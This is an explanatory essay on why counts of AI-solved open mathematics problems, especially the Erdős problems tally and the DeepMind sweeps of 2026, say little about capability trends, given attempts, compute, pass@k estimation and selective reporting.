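# Why published counts of AI successes do not show capability trends: compute, run selection and reporting bias

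## What a count of successes depends on

Claims about progress in artificial intelligence often rest on counts of published successes, such as the number of open mathematical problems that AI systems have solved. Such a count depends on what the systems can do, and also on how many problems people gave them, how often they tried each one, how much computing they paid for and which outcomes they announced. The best-known examples of 2026 came from mathematics. OpenAI announced one AI solution to a famous open problem in May and had published hundreds of AI-written manuscripts by October. These two numbers alone do not show how much the systems improved in between, because a system that did not improve at all could have produced both.

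### Attempts, runs, harnesses and compute

An attempt is one try by one AI system at one problem. Anthropic calls this a "trial" in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, and makes several per task because a model's output varies from one to the next. A run is one pass of one system over a list of problems, so three runs over 100 problems make 300 attempts.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. It lets a language model, which on its own only produces text, run code, consult papers, keep notes and start again after an error. As Anthropic points out, any test of an "agent" tests the model and the harness together, so a better harness can raise a score while the model stays the same.

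Inference compute is the computing a trained model uses while it works on a problem. People measure it in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), hours or dollars. A team can use more of it by letting each attempt run longer or by making more attempts, and both usually produce more successes.

Finally, a count of successes depends on the denominator, the number of problems or attempts from which the published successes came. Some records include it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, four mathematicians spent the first months of 2025 applying AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and gradually improves computer programs, to 67 problems. The system improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Without the total of 67, readers couldn't tell whether the 23 improved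 results were a third of the problems or one in a thousand.

### The expected published count

Take a single problem first. Suppose a system solves it with probability p in one attempt. It then fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one attempt therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Someone still has to publish the success, which happens with some probability r. Adding up over all the problems that anyone tried gives

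expected published count = Σ r × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

where p, n and r can differ from problem to problem. The published count is one number, and every problem brings three unknowns to the other side of the equation. The table applies the formula to lists on which all problems are equally hard.

| Problems tried | Attempts at each | p | r | Expected published successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 100% | 1 |
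| 500 | 1 | 1% | 100% | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 100% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 50% | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1% | 100% | 395 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.5% | 100% | 24 |

The chance of success per attempt is 1% in every row but the last, but the expected count rises from 1 to 395 because the number of attempts rises from 100 to 50,000. In the last row, the chance of success per attempt is half that in the first row, yet the expected count is 24 times as high.

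The calculation is simpler if all M problems are equally hard. When n × p is well below 1, the chance of at least one success on a problem is close to n × p, so the M problems yield roughly r × M × n × p published successes. The ratio between two such counts is the product of the changes in r, M, n and p, so a reader who wants to know how much p changed has to know how the other three did. A three-hundredfold rise could come from ten times as many problems, five times as many attempts at each, twice the chance of publication and a threefold rise in p. It could also come from p alone, or p could have fallen while the other factors together rose more than three hundredfold.

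Small counts also vary by chance. With 100 single attempts at p = 1%, the expected count is 1, but the actual count is zero about 37% of the time and three or more about 8% of the time. A single success in spring is therefore compatible with a wide range of underlying rates, even when the number of attempts is known. Many tallies are also cumulative, so they cannot fall except through corrections, and they will keep rising if an unchanged system keeps trying new problems.

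The chance of success, p, depends on the harness, the budget per attempt and the amount of human help as well as on the model. If a team lets each attempt run for three days instead of an hour, p may rise considerably with no change to the model. Whether this counts as a gain in ability depends on the question. The source of the gain matters for extrapolating the improvement of models, but it may not matter to someone who wants to know what the technology can now deliver.

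The formula also assumes that someone can recognise a correct solution among the n attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses a log of 256 attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but the model's most common answer was correct for only 45%. A user who could not check the answers and chose the most common one would have lost nearly half of the available successes. In part of mathematics, teams can reject wrong proofs automatically by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Extra attempts therefore lead to extra published results more readily there than in fields where experts must read every candidate.

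### When problems differ in difficulty

The term (1 − p)^n is valid only if attempts at the same problem are independent, meaning that for a fixed p, one failure does not change the chance of the next. This seems nearly true for repeated sampling from an unchanged model. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on the 500 problems and found that the success rate on a given problem varied little between sessions beyond ordinary sampling noise. The assumption is less reliable in research practice, where a mathematician may read a failed attempt and rewrite the instructions for the next one, which changes p.

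A more serious error comes from using one average p for problems that differ in difficulty. Suppose 10 problems out of 100 have p = 10% and the other 90 are out of the system's reach, with p = 0. The average is still 1%, and one attempt at each problem still gives one expected success. Ten attempts at each give about 6.5 successes, compared with 9.6 if every problem had p = 1%. A hundred attempts at each give almost exactly 10, compared with 63 in the uniform case, and further attempts cannot raise the total above 10.

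Bay and Yearick prove the general result. The chance that a problem stays unsolved after n attempts, (1 − p)^n, curves upwards in p, so its average over unequal problems is larger than its value at the average p. The uniform calculation therefore gives an upper bound on the expected share of problems solved. As attempts increase, the solved share of a list approaches the share of problems with p above zero.

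The gap is large in real data. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, measured inference compute by the number of samples and tracked how coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose with it. According to Bay and Yearick's summary of the project's logs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 27% of its attempts right on MATH, a set of competition problems, and reached 98% coverage at 10,000 attempts per problem. If all the problems had been equally hard, about 13 attempts per problem would have been enough to reach that coverage.

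Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the slow climb in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, which they confirmed on 128 MATH problems with a family of small models. Over a whole list, the unsolved share can shrink far more slowly, as a power law n^(−b) in the number of attempts n, when enough problems have success rates very close to zero. The easy problems are solved early, which leaves mostly the few very hard ones. If the exponent b is 0.3, each halving of the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

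Open research problems appear to be at least as uneven. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports one AI system's repeated attempts at a list drawn from the Erdős problems, roughly 1,200 questions posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős and catalogued on a public website. The system settled one conjecture in all six of its attempts but none of 56 others in 172 attempts, though budgets and settings varied between attempts.

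This unevenness affects how a count grows. With one attempt per problem, the expected number of successes depends only on the number of problems and their average p, so five times as many problems of the same mix still yield five times as many successes. Repeated attempts at the same problems add fewer and fewer new successes. A team with a fixed budget will often get a higher count by trying more problems than by repeating attempts, and a higher one still by choosing problems that few people have studied. Choosing those problems raises the average p on the team's list, although the system has not changed.

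### pass@k

The standard measure of an AI system's success over repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. A benchmark score is usually the average pass@k over all its problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularized the measure, which came from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. The model and problems were the same, but a reader who saw the two scores in consecutive announcements could easily think the second came from a new generation of model.

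Uneven difficulty also affects the two scores. Chen and colleagues give three sample problems on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred attempts make success virtually certain on the first two, but the third still goes unsolved about 61% of the time.

Measuring pass@k by making exactly k attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues therefore made a larger number n of attempts at each problem (200 in their case), counted the c that succeeded, and computed

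pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose 2 out of 10 attempts succeed and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts out of the ten, and 56 of them miss both successes, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain success rate.

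Chen and colleagues show that the average of their estimator over many repetitions of the experiment is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. They also show that putting the observed rate into the earlier formula, which here gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, is biased. The result is too low on average, because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises.

The pass@k estimator needs both the number of correct samples, c, and the total number of samples, n, and it works only for k up to n. An announcement that an AI system has solved an open problem usually reports one success (c = 1) but not the number of attempts (n), so the result is like a pass@k score with an unknown k.

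### How unpublished failures change the visible success rate

Instead of relying on the count, some readers form an impression of how often AI succeeds from all the attempts they happen to hear about. This impression is also biased, because whether they hear about an attempt can depend on how it turned out. Statisticians have long studied the same effect in the results of experiments. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* says that a publication bias exists whenever the probability that a study reaches the literature depends on its results.

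Let a be the probability that a successful attempt becomes public and b the probability that a failed one does. Out of all attempts, a share p × a consists of published successes and a share (1 − p) × b of published failures. The success rate among published attempts is therefore

visible success rate = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In a social-media post of 17 January, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) put the true success rate of AI tools on Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", citing a project by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that recorded failures along with successes. On that estimate, 2% is a realistic value for p. If we assume for illustration that 90% of successes and 1% of failures become public, then 10,000 attempts produce 200 successes, of which 180 become public, and 9,800 failures, of which 98 become public. The visible success rate is 180 out of 278,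 or about 65%, which is more than thirty times the true rate.

The visible odds of success equal the true odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by a / b, which is 90 here. Only the ratio of the two publication chances matters, so the visible rate is accurate even in a field where people publish few results, as long as they are equally likely to publish a success or a failure. If nobody publishes failures, the visible rate is 100% for every p above zero.

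Selective reporting also obscures changes over time. The visible rate rises from 65% to 79% if p doubles from 2% to 4%, but it rises by the same amount if p stays at 2% and people become half as likely to publish a failure. A reader of the published record alone cannot tell which of these happened.

Tao describes two filters that keep b low. A person or company whose tool makes no real progress on a problem has little reason to say so, and any negative reports that do appear are less likely to spread on social media. He also explains how a low success rate can still produce a long list of successes. One or two per cent of more than 600 open problems is a sizeable number, and most of the problems solved were near the easy end of the range. The estimate of one or two per cent dates from January 2026 and describes the tools of that time.

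In principle, one can work backwards from the visible rate to the true one, given outside information about how publication depends on results. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) does this for published studies in economics and psychology. It estimates the probability of publication as a function of a study's result, using either systematic replications or collections of many studies of the same question, and then corrects the published estimates. For AI mathematics, the nearest equivalent to a systematic replication is an experiment that tries a fixed list of problems and reports every outcome.

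### What announcements usually leave out

Tao returned to the subject in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026), an essay that grew out of his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians. He writes that most of the evidence on AI's mathematical ability comes from outside controlled scientific conditions. People announce successes but not failures, and the announcements often omit the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the compute used, and how much the problem overlaps with earlier literature.

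The number of attempts is n in the count formula, and readers cannot calculate a success rate without it. Compute determines the price of each attempt and, through the attempt's length, also affects p, the chance that it succeeds. A proof that cost a few hundred dollars and one that cost a few hundred thousand each add one to the count, but they support different predictions about what the system will do next month on an ordinary budget.

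Human help is harder to put into a formula. A mathematician may pick a promising problem, suggest a method, spot an error in an argument or repair its last step. Each of these raises the chance of success, so p describes the person and the system together. Adamczewski and Bloom add that such projects tend to involve mathematically sophisticated users who have not published their prompts, so outsiders cannot judge how much human insight guided the search.

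What a success consists of depends on how much the solution overlaps with earlier literature. At one extreme, the system finds or reproduces a published solution. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly through literature search. At the other extreme, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, a system may recombine known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. Experts can find it hard to tell where a given solution falls between the two.

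Adamczewski and Bloom describe the announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator" and add a fifth gap to Tao's list: nobody systematically gives different models the same problems. So when a new model solves a problem, it is unclear whether last year's model would also have solved it if someone had tried it.

Tao's essay makes these gaps easy to spot with a deliberately vague conjecture that some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Two people who disagree about whether AI "can do research mathematics" may simply be specifying each "some" differently. A published report of a success gives the tool and the task, but often omits the expense, the supervision and the success rate.

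### Existence, rate and trend

People draw three kinds of conclusion from published successes, and each needs different evidence.

An existence claim is a claim that a system can do something at least once. One verified success is enough to establish it, however many failures went unreported, because earlier wrong proofs don't make a correct proof wrong. Such claims can be important. Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, has criticised using its list to measure AI progress, but he and Adamczewski call the AI solutions to three famous problems on it a watershed. The main threats to an existence claim are human help and overlap with the literature, because either could mean that the system did not produce the result itself. Failures are much weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability than a success is that it has one. If a system fails in all of five independent attempts, its chance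 of success per attempt could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level; after 100 failures the limit is about 3%. An announcement also shows only that the ability existed by a certain date, and an earlier model may have had it unnoticed.

A rate claim gives the share of attempts, or of problems, on which a system succeeds for a given budget. Supporting it requires the total number of attempts or problems and all the outcomes. The British AI Security Institute says in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that it usually reports its test results as the fraction of attempts that succeed across a set of tasks. The claim has to include the budget, since Codex's 28.8% and 70.2% are both correct for different budgets. It also has to specify the kind of success that the user needs. A mathematician with a proof checker may be content with one success in a hundred attempts. A company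 that lets an agent deal with its customers needs it to succeed every time, and Anthropic calculates that a system with a 75% success rate will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

To show that the success rate is rising, one needs at least two rates, from different dates or different generations of model, measured on the same or comparably hard problems with the same budget, harness and human help. Two published counts do not meet this standard unless the numbers of problems and attempts and the rules for publication are also available. Even two properly measured rates may be too imprecise to show a rise when successes are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% with the usual statistical test, an experimenter would need roughly 1,100 independent attempts at each date, each on a different problem. That is more than the total number of Erdős problems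 open when Tao made his estimate, which was about 600.

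## The public tally of Erdős problems solved with AI

### The website and the meaning of "open"

The Erdős problems became an informal benchmark for AI largely because Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collected them in one place. Erdős had scattered them over more than a thousand papers and many letters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom struggled to keep track of which were solved, so in early 2023 he began a list for his own use and put a couple of hundred problems on a website, erdosproblems.com. Each problem now has a page with a status and, since August 2025, a comment thread.

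According to a disclaimer on the problem pages, the status "open" reflects the current belief of the site's owner, Bloom. In practice, Sawhney and Sellke write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 before discovering that someone had already solved it in a paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", which does not identify the problem.

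A problem can therefore leave the open list because someone solves it or finds an existing solution in an old paper. Both were happening before AI played much part. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved", and some of those solutions were years old.

### The claim of October 2025

In October 2025 Sawhney, then at Columbia University, gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of problem 339, and the model found a published solution on the first try. He contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, and they asked GPT-5 to search the literature on every problem the site listed as open. They found complete solutions to ten problems and partial progress on about ten others.

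Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, then wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Readers took this to mean that the model had proved ten new theorems. Bloom called it "a dramatic misinterpretation", because GPT-5 had only located papers he had missed. The Decoder reported that Weil's post disappeared and the researchers admitted the mistake.

The ten successes were real successes at literature search. Some took considerable skill. The paper that settled problem 515 never mentions Erdős or his question and proves a more general statement in different vocabulary. The answer to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems, and most of the underlying work was in another paper, in German. The 685 problems open at the end of October give a rough denominator, and the ten complete finds come to about 1.5% of them. That percentage doesn't measure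 how often GPT-5 could prove an open problem.

More careful users made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted an AI proof of problem 333 and called it the first fully autonomous solution of its kind. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find earlier work that proved the result.

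The episode also changed the meaning of the label. Bloom, Tao and others began to report on the site when a literature search had found no solution. Sawhney and Sellke describe these reports as a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. By the spring of 2026, people had often searched the literature for a problem still listed as open, which nobody had done a year earlier. A later AI solution was therefore more likely to be new, whichever model produced it.

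### What the wiki counts

Tao started a community wiki to record what AI tools had contributed to each problem. In January 2026 Tao described four broad kinds of contribution:

1. AI systems working alone produced short solutions by standard techniques, often close to something already published.
2. AI systems modified or strengthened an existing solution.
3. People and AI systems worked together at length on harder and more original solutions.
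4. Mathematicians wrote difficult papers by mostly traditional means and used AI for code, references or pictures.

He saw a trade-off between the AI's share of the work and the difficulty or novelty of the result, so a combined total of the four kinds has no clear meaning.

The wiki later adopted finer categories. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) took the following counts from it in September 2026. By then the page was no longer updated, and its data ended on 30 June.

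| Wiki category | Problems | What the entries record |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | Little human involvement, no comparable published work found |
| AI alongside literature | 24 | Little human involvement, comparable work found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | Little human involvement, comparable work known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
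| Literature search | 77 | AI-assisted search for earlier work |
| Formalization | 184 | A proof or result put into a form that a computer can check |
| Rewriting | 9 | Help with wording or exposition |
| Computation | 3 | Help with calculations |

Depending on which of the first four rows are included, a published count could be 57, 118 or 234, and the last two figures would count some problems more than once because the categories overlap. The entries also mix full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones. The site's public database allows a rough check. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* reconstructs the database's history from September 2025 onwards. By the end of June 2026, 146 listed problems had changed to resolved and another 53 had been added already resolved. These 199 include all the problems people solved without AI, so the 234 entries in the first four rows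 must contain many repeats or many results that did not settle a problem.

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reported in February 2026 that about 100 problems had moved to "solved" with AI help since October. That figure is just as hard to reconcile with the database. From October to January, 80 listed problems changed to resolved, with or without AI, and 24 more were already resolved when added. Either AI helped resolve nearly all of them, or the figure included contributions that did not change a problem's status.

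The magazine also counted at least two original proofs of previously unsolved problems with little human input. Comparing those two with the 57 standalone entries in June does not show a nearly thirtyfold rise in five months, because the two were valid proofs, while the 57 include partial and unverified results. Entries also move between categories when someone finds earlier work. For these reasons, *From Solvers to Research* does not treat the counts as a growth series.

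The wiki records contributions, so it normally omits fruitless attempts, and *From Solvers to Research* notes that the wiki gives no figure for how many problems anyone tried. Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a project by Ivanisvili and Seven, records the failures that the wiki leaves out.

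### What the dated totals show

The site's overall totals include every solution, so they don't depend on how AI contributions are classified. The figures below come from a MetaFilter post by escabeche (2024) in *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, Sawhney and Sellke, the site's totals for January 2026, Quanta Magazine and Willems.

| Date | Problems listed | Solved | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
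| April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 |

The number of problems listed as solved grew partly because Bloom kept adding problems, some of which already had solutions. It rose by 193 between April 2024 and September 2025, to 352. Even if all 111 status changes of 2024 and early 2025 fell within that period, at least about 80 of the 193 must have come from Bloom's additions. The number of unsolved problems is also a poor measure. It rose between October and January, during a burst of AI activity, because new problems were added faster than existing ones came off the unsolved list.

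From January to August 2026, the number of solved problems rose by 82 and the list grew by 38. Ignoring occasional removals and reversals, this means that between 44 and 82 problems went from unsolved to solved while on the list: 44 if all 38 added problems were already solved, and 82 if none were. The totals don't show how many of these changes were due to AI.

One could estimate AI's contribution by subtracting the human one. The 111 changes over the 20 months to August 2025 amount to about 39 in seven months. If that rate had continued, between 5 and 43 changes would be left for AI. That assumption is weak, because the site had many more active users in 2026, while some of its strongest problem-solvers had lost interest. Noga Alon of Princeton, who estimates that he has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying once AI began to solve them.

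Some solutions do not fit this division. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, problem 90, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another famous Erdős conjecture. The second disproof was their work, but it might not have taken the form it did without the first.

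The definition of "open" also matters when measuring small changes. Huschenbeth (2026) noted in a discussion among Lean users that the site colours a problem as open if its status is "open", "verifiable" or "falsifiable", and colours most other statuses as solved. Willems also counts problems as unresolved if standard axioms cannot settle them or if they need only a finite computation. On 17 October 2026 there were about 625 open problems by the first rule and 645 by the second. This gap of 20 is larger than the increase in solved problems since August.

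### Testing the tally as a time series

A trend in AI ability should be easier to see in monthly counts. *Erdős problems in the AI era* gives how many listed problems changed to resolved in each full month from October 2025 to September 2026: 28, 3, 21, 28, 8, 8, 22, 19, 3, 12, 5 and 14. The average is about 14 a month, two and a half times the earlier rate, so something clearly changed around the autumn of 2025.

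There is no sign of a rise within those twelve months. There were 96 changes in the first six months and 75 in the last six, although the second half included the AI results that most impressed mathematicians. Only five changes date from August 2026, when OpenAI announced ten new results, including solutions to three Erdős problems. Since this decrease does not show that AI systems became worse at mathematics, an increase from 75 to 96 would not have proved that they had improved.

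The decrease may mean little. If problems were resolved independently at a steady rate of 14 a month, nearly all the monthly numbers would be between 7 and 22. Five of the twelve are outside that range, so the changes must come in clusters, as they would if one literature search or one team settled several problems at once. The dates also show when the database was updated, which can be well after a proof.

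### What changed besides the models

Several factors that affect the published count changed during this period. The comment threads of August 2025 gave people a place to exchange ideas and post solutions, and the October episode brought publicity. In December, Barreto and Price began giving GPT-5.2 batches of problems. In early 2026, the large AI companies took an interest because a single public list of open problems was convenient for testing their systems. In August, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected 50 claims that AI had helped resolve an open problem, 14 of which explicitly concerned Erdős problems.

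The number of attempts per problem rose by an unknown amount. Price asked a chatbot for a solution, gave the answer to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until a workable solution emerged. The site records one solved problem regardless of how many rounds this took.

People also became better at prompting. Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to write prompts that presented problems as easier than they were. This raised the chance of success per attempt without any change to the model.

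Some evidence suggests that the number of people trying mattered a great deal. Before the unit distance result, Bloom was surprised that most of the new AI solutions had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though the companies had stronger models internally. Perhaps the companies tried fewer of the easy problems, or published less of what they found. Either way, the tally up to May 2026 depended heavily on volunteers' free time.

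The time experts had to check proofs also limited the tally. Tao wrote in August 2026 that sites such as Bloom's held dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that a substantial number were still waiting for an expert to volunteer to vouch for them. Bloom complained of 100- to 200-page papers that AI had written and checked and that no human would ever read. A better model might double the number of correct proofs people submit without adding to that month's tally, if experts have no time to check them.

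### Why a steady count can hide improvement

The distortions described so far mostly make a rising count look more impressive than it should. Running out of easy problems has the opposite effect, because a system that tries the whole list solves the easiest ones first and leaves the harder ones for the next system.

Suppose 600 problems are open, and a system has a 50% chance of solving each of 30 of them, a 2% chance for each of another 100 and no chance for the rest. Its first run over the list yields 17 solutions on average. A second run on the problems still open yields between 9 and 10, and a third about 6. For the second run to yield 17 again, the system's chance of solving each of the harder problems would have to rise from 2% to almost 10%, so the count per run would stay flat despite a nearly fivefold improvement on those problems.

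Something like this probably happened, since the early successes were mostly on easier problems. In January Tao saw no sign yet that the median Erdős problem was within reach. Depletion was part of Bloom's plan for the site, as he hoped modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

It is unclear how much the supply of easy problems has shrunk, because Bloom kept adding problems to the list. The list grew by 229 problems between September 2025 and October 2026, and about 175 of these were unsolved when added. If many of the new problems were easy, they would have offset the depletion. Nobody has published a difficulty rating for the whole list that would settle this.

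The tally also counts every problem equally. Solving the unit distance conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle since 1946, added one to the tally, and so did solving a question that no one had looked at for forty years. If AI systems move from neglected questions to problems like the unit distance conjecture, the monthly count may fall even though their ability has grown a great deal.

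Finally, some successes stay private, either temporarily or permanently. A company can hold back a proof until it wants to announce it. OpenAI released its August and October results in batches, so the dates in the public record reflect its release schedule as well as its models' progress.

### Bloom's objection and the case for the record

Adamczewski and Bloom explain that Bloom objects to using his site as a benchmark because the problems differ hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people had put into them. Many of the problems AI solved were obscure questions that mathematicians had forgotten until they appeared on the site, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Solving such a problem shows that a system can correctly apply known methods to a neglected question. That ability is useful, but it is weak evidence that the system can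 solve problems on which experts have already tried those methods.

The three famous problems he exempts are numbers 90, 146 and 183, each the subject of numerous papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports his rough estimate that AI had solved three to five problems of the calibre he had in mind by August 2026. The wiki had 57 standalone entries two months earlier, so the total depends strongly on how difficult a problem must be to count. To address this, he chose 68 hard and significant problems in advance as a separate benchmark.

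The list is also narrow, with most of its problems in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory. These areas have proved more accessible to language models than others. The catalogue in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) contains slightly more problems from the Kourovka notebook, a long-running collection in group theory, than from Bloom's site. A count of AI solutions to the notebook's problems might have looked quite different over the same year.

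The tally is still useful. Each entry concerns a definite question that a mathematician posed without any AI system in mind, and anyone can look up the claimed answer. Few other claims about AI ability can be inspected in this much detail, and errors can come to light quickly, as they did with problem 333. On 17 October 2026 the database recorded a solution checked in Lean for 313 of the 576 resolved problems, or 54%. Such a check rules out gaps in the argument, provided that the Lean statement matches the question Erdős intended and is not a weaker version of it.

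The problems range from forgotten exercises to famous conjectures. This uneven difficulty makes the count misleading, but it helps a reader who looks at individual problems, because they can show progress at many levels. In January 2026 the notable AI result was problem 728, a question about divisibility that few people had studied. In May it was the unit distance conjecture, with a proof that the Fields medallist Tim Gowers said he would have recommended to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. The difference between those two results is better evidence of growing ability than any change in the monthly totals, though more attempts and more computing may explain part of the difference.

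## Experiments that report every problem tried

In a sweep, a team fixes a list of problems in advance, tries all of them and reports every outcome. A sweep therefore records the number of problems tried, which the public tally lacks. Google DeepMind published two sweeps of open Erdős problems in the first half of 2026, and Ivanisvili and Seven's database collects attempts from volunteers. Each of these records is usually summarised as a success rate of one to three per cent on Erdős problems, but each could also support quite different figures.

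### Gemini on 700 open problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt at all 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open in early December 2025. The team used Aletheia, a research agent based on Google's Gemini Deep Think model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. An AI checker then read the answers and passed 212 as possibly correct. The team needed this filter because they did not have enough experts to read 700 answers.

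Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then removed wrong answers until 27 candidates remained for specialists to examine closely. The team reached a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 answers. The other 12 stayed ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

| Stage | Number | Share of 700 problems | Share of 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% | – |
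| Answers the AI checker passed | 212 | 30.3% | – |
| Answers with a definite human verdict | 200 | 28.6% | 100% |
| Correct on the literal statement | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Correct on the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Apparently new and settling the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A headline would most likely use 13, the number in the paper's abstract. "AI resolves 13 open Erdős problems" would be accurate if "open" meant only that the website labels them open. A writer could also report 31.5% for correct answers or 0.6% for new ones, a 55-fold difference within a single run. Four out of 700 is the right figure for a claim that AI can produce new mathematics.

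Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were valid for some reading of the problem but missed what Erdős meant, and many of these were trivial. The usual cause was an ambiguous technical term. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, so it would, for example, take "convolution" in the wrong one of two standard senses. Better instructions might have turned some of the 50 into serious attempts, so the 1.9% depends on the harness as well as the model. Sometimes the error was in the source. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question, but experts then told the team that Erdős himself had written it down wrongly.

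Nine of the 13 remaining answers were not new. In five cases Aletheia found that a published paper already contained the solution. In the other four it seems to have worked out a proof by itself, and the team later found an earlier one. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered problem 1089, though its authors seemed unaware that they had settled a question of Erdős.

The number of new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts searched the literature, which cut the rate from 1.3% to 0.6% without anyone finding a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues describe their classification as an upper bound on novelty, so the rate could fall further. They also judge that none of the four solutions would make a research paper by itself, and consider only the solution to problem 1051 slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest.

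Counting problem 1051 as a success depended on a judgement call. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because a key step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving details. Because they could not agree, the paper prints a proof from a later run, which the team did only on problems already in the successful group. The team disclosed this and promised to release both versions. Under the stricter standard of the mathematician who rejected the answer, the December sweep would have produced 12 meaningful successes and three new ones, without the most interesting of them.

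The 0.6% also understates the share of the list that AI could solve at the time. Shortly after the sweep, other people used AI, mostly GPT-5.2 Pro, to find new solutions to six problems that Aletheia had not solved. With Aletheia's four, that makes ten new solutions, or 1.4% of the 700 problems. The 1.4% is not a success rate for any one system, and nobody knows how many attempts the extra six took. The team graded only the answers that Aletheia's checker passed, so it may also have missed some correct ones.

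### Formal proofs for 353 statements

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, avoided most of the grading by requiring every proof to be in Lean. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts with a file that contains a formal statement and a gap for the proof. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, and Lean's error messages guide its next edit. The version used for the sweep ran several of these working sessions, which the team call episodes, in parallel. It stored partial proofs in a shared database, where a cheaper model ranked them, and could hand smaller steps to AlphaProof, an earlier Google system for olympiad-level proofs in Lean.

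The list consisted of all 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems in Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection, as of early February 2026. The team gave up on a statement after 3,000 episodes without a proof. The system settled nine of the 353, or 2.5%, and experts then confirmed that each Lean statement matched the original question.

Volunteers, not the team, had chosen which problems to formalise as the 353 statements, and some problems are much easier to express in Lean than others. A problem is also easier for such a system if Lean's library already contains the theory the problem requires. The 2.5% rate therefore applies to this collection and may not hold for the website's open problems as a whole.

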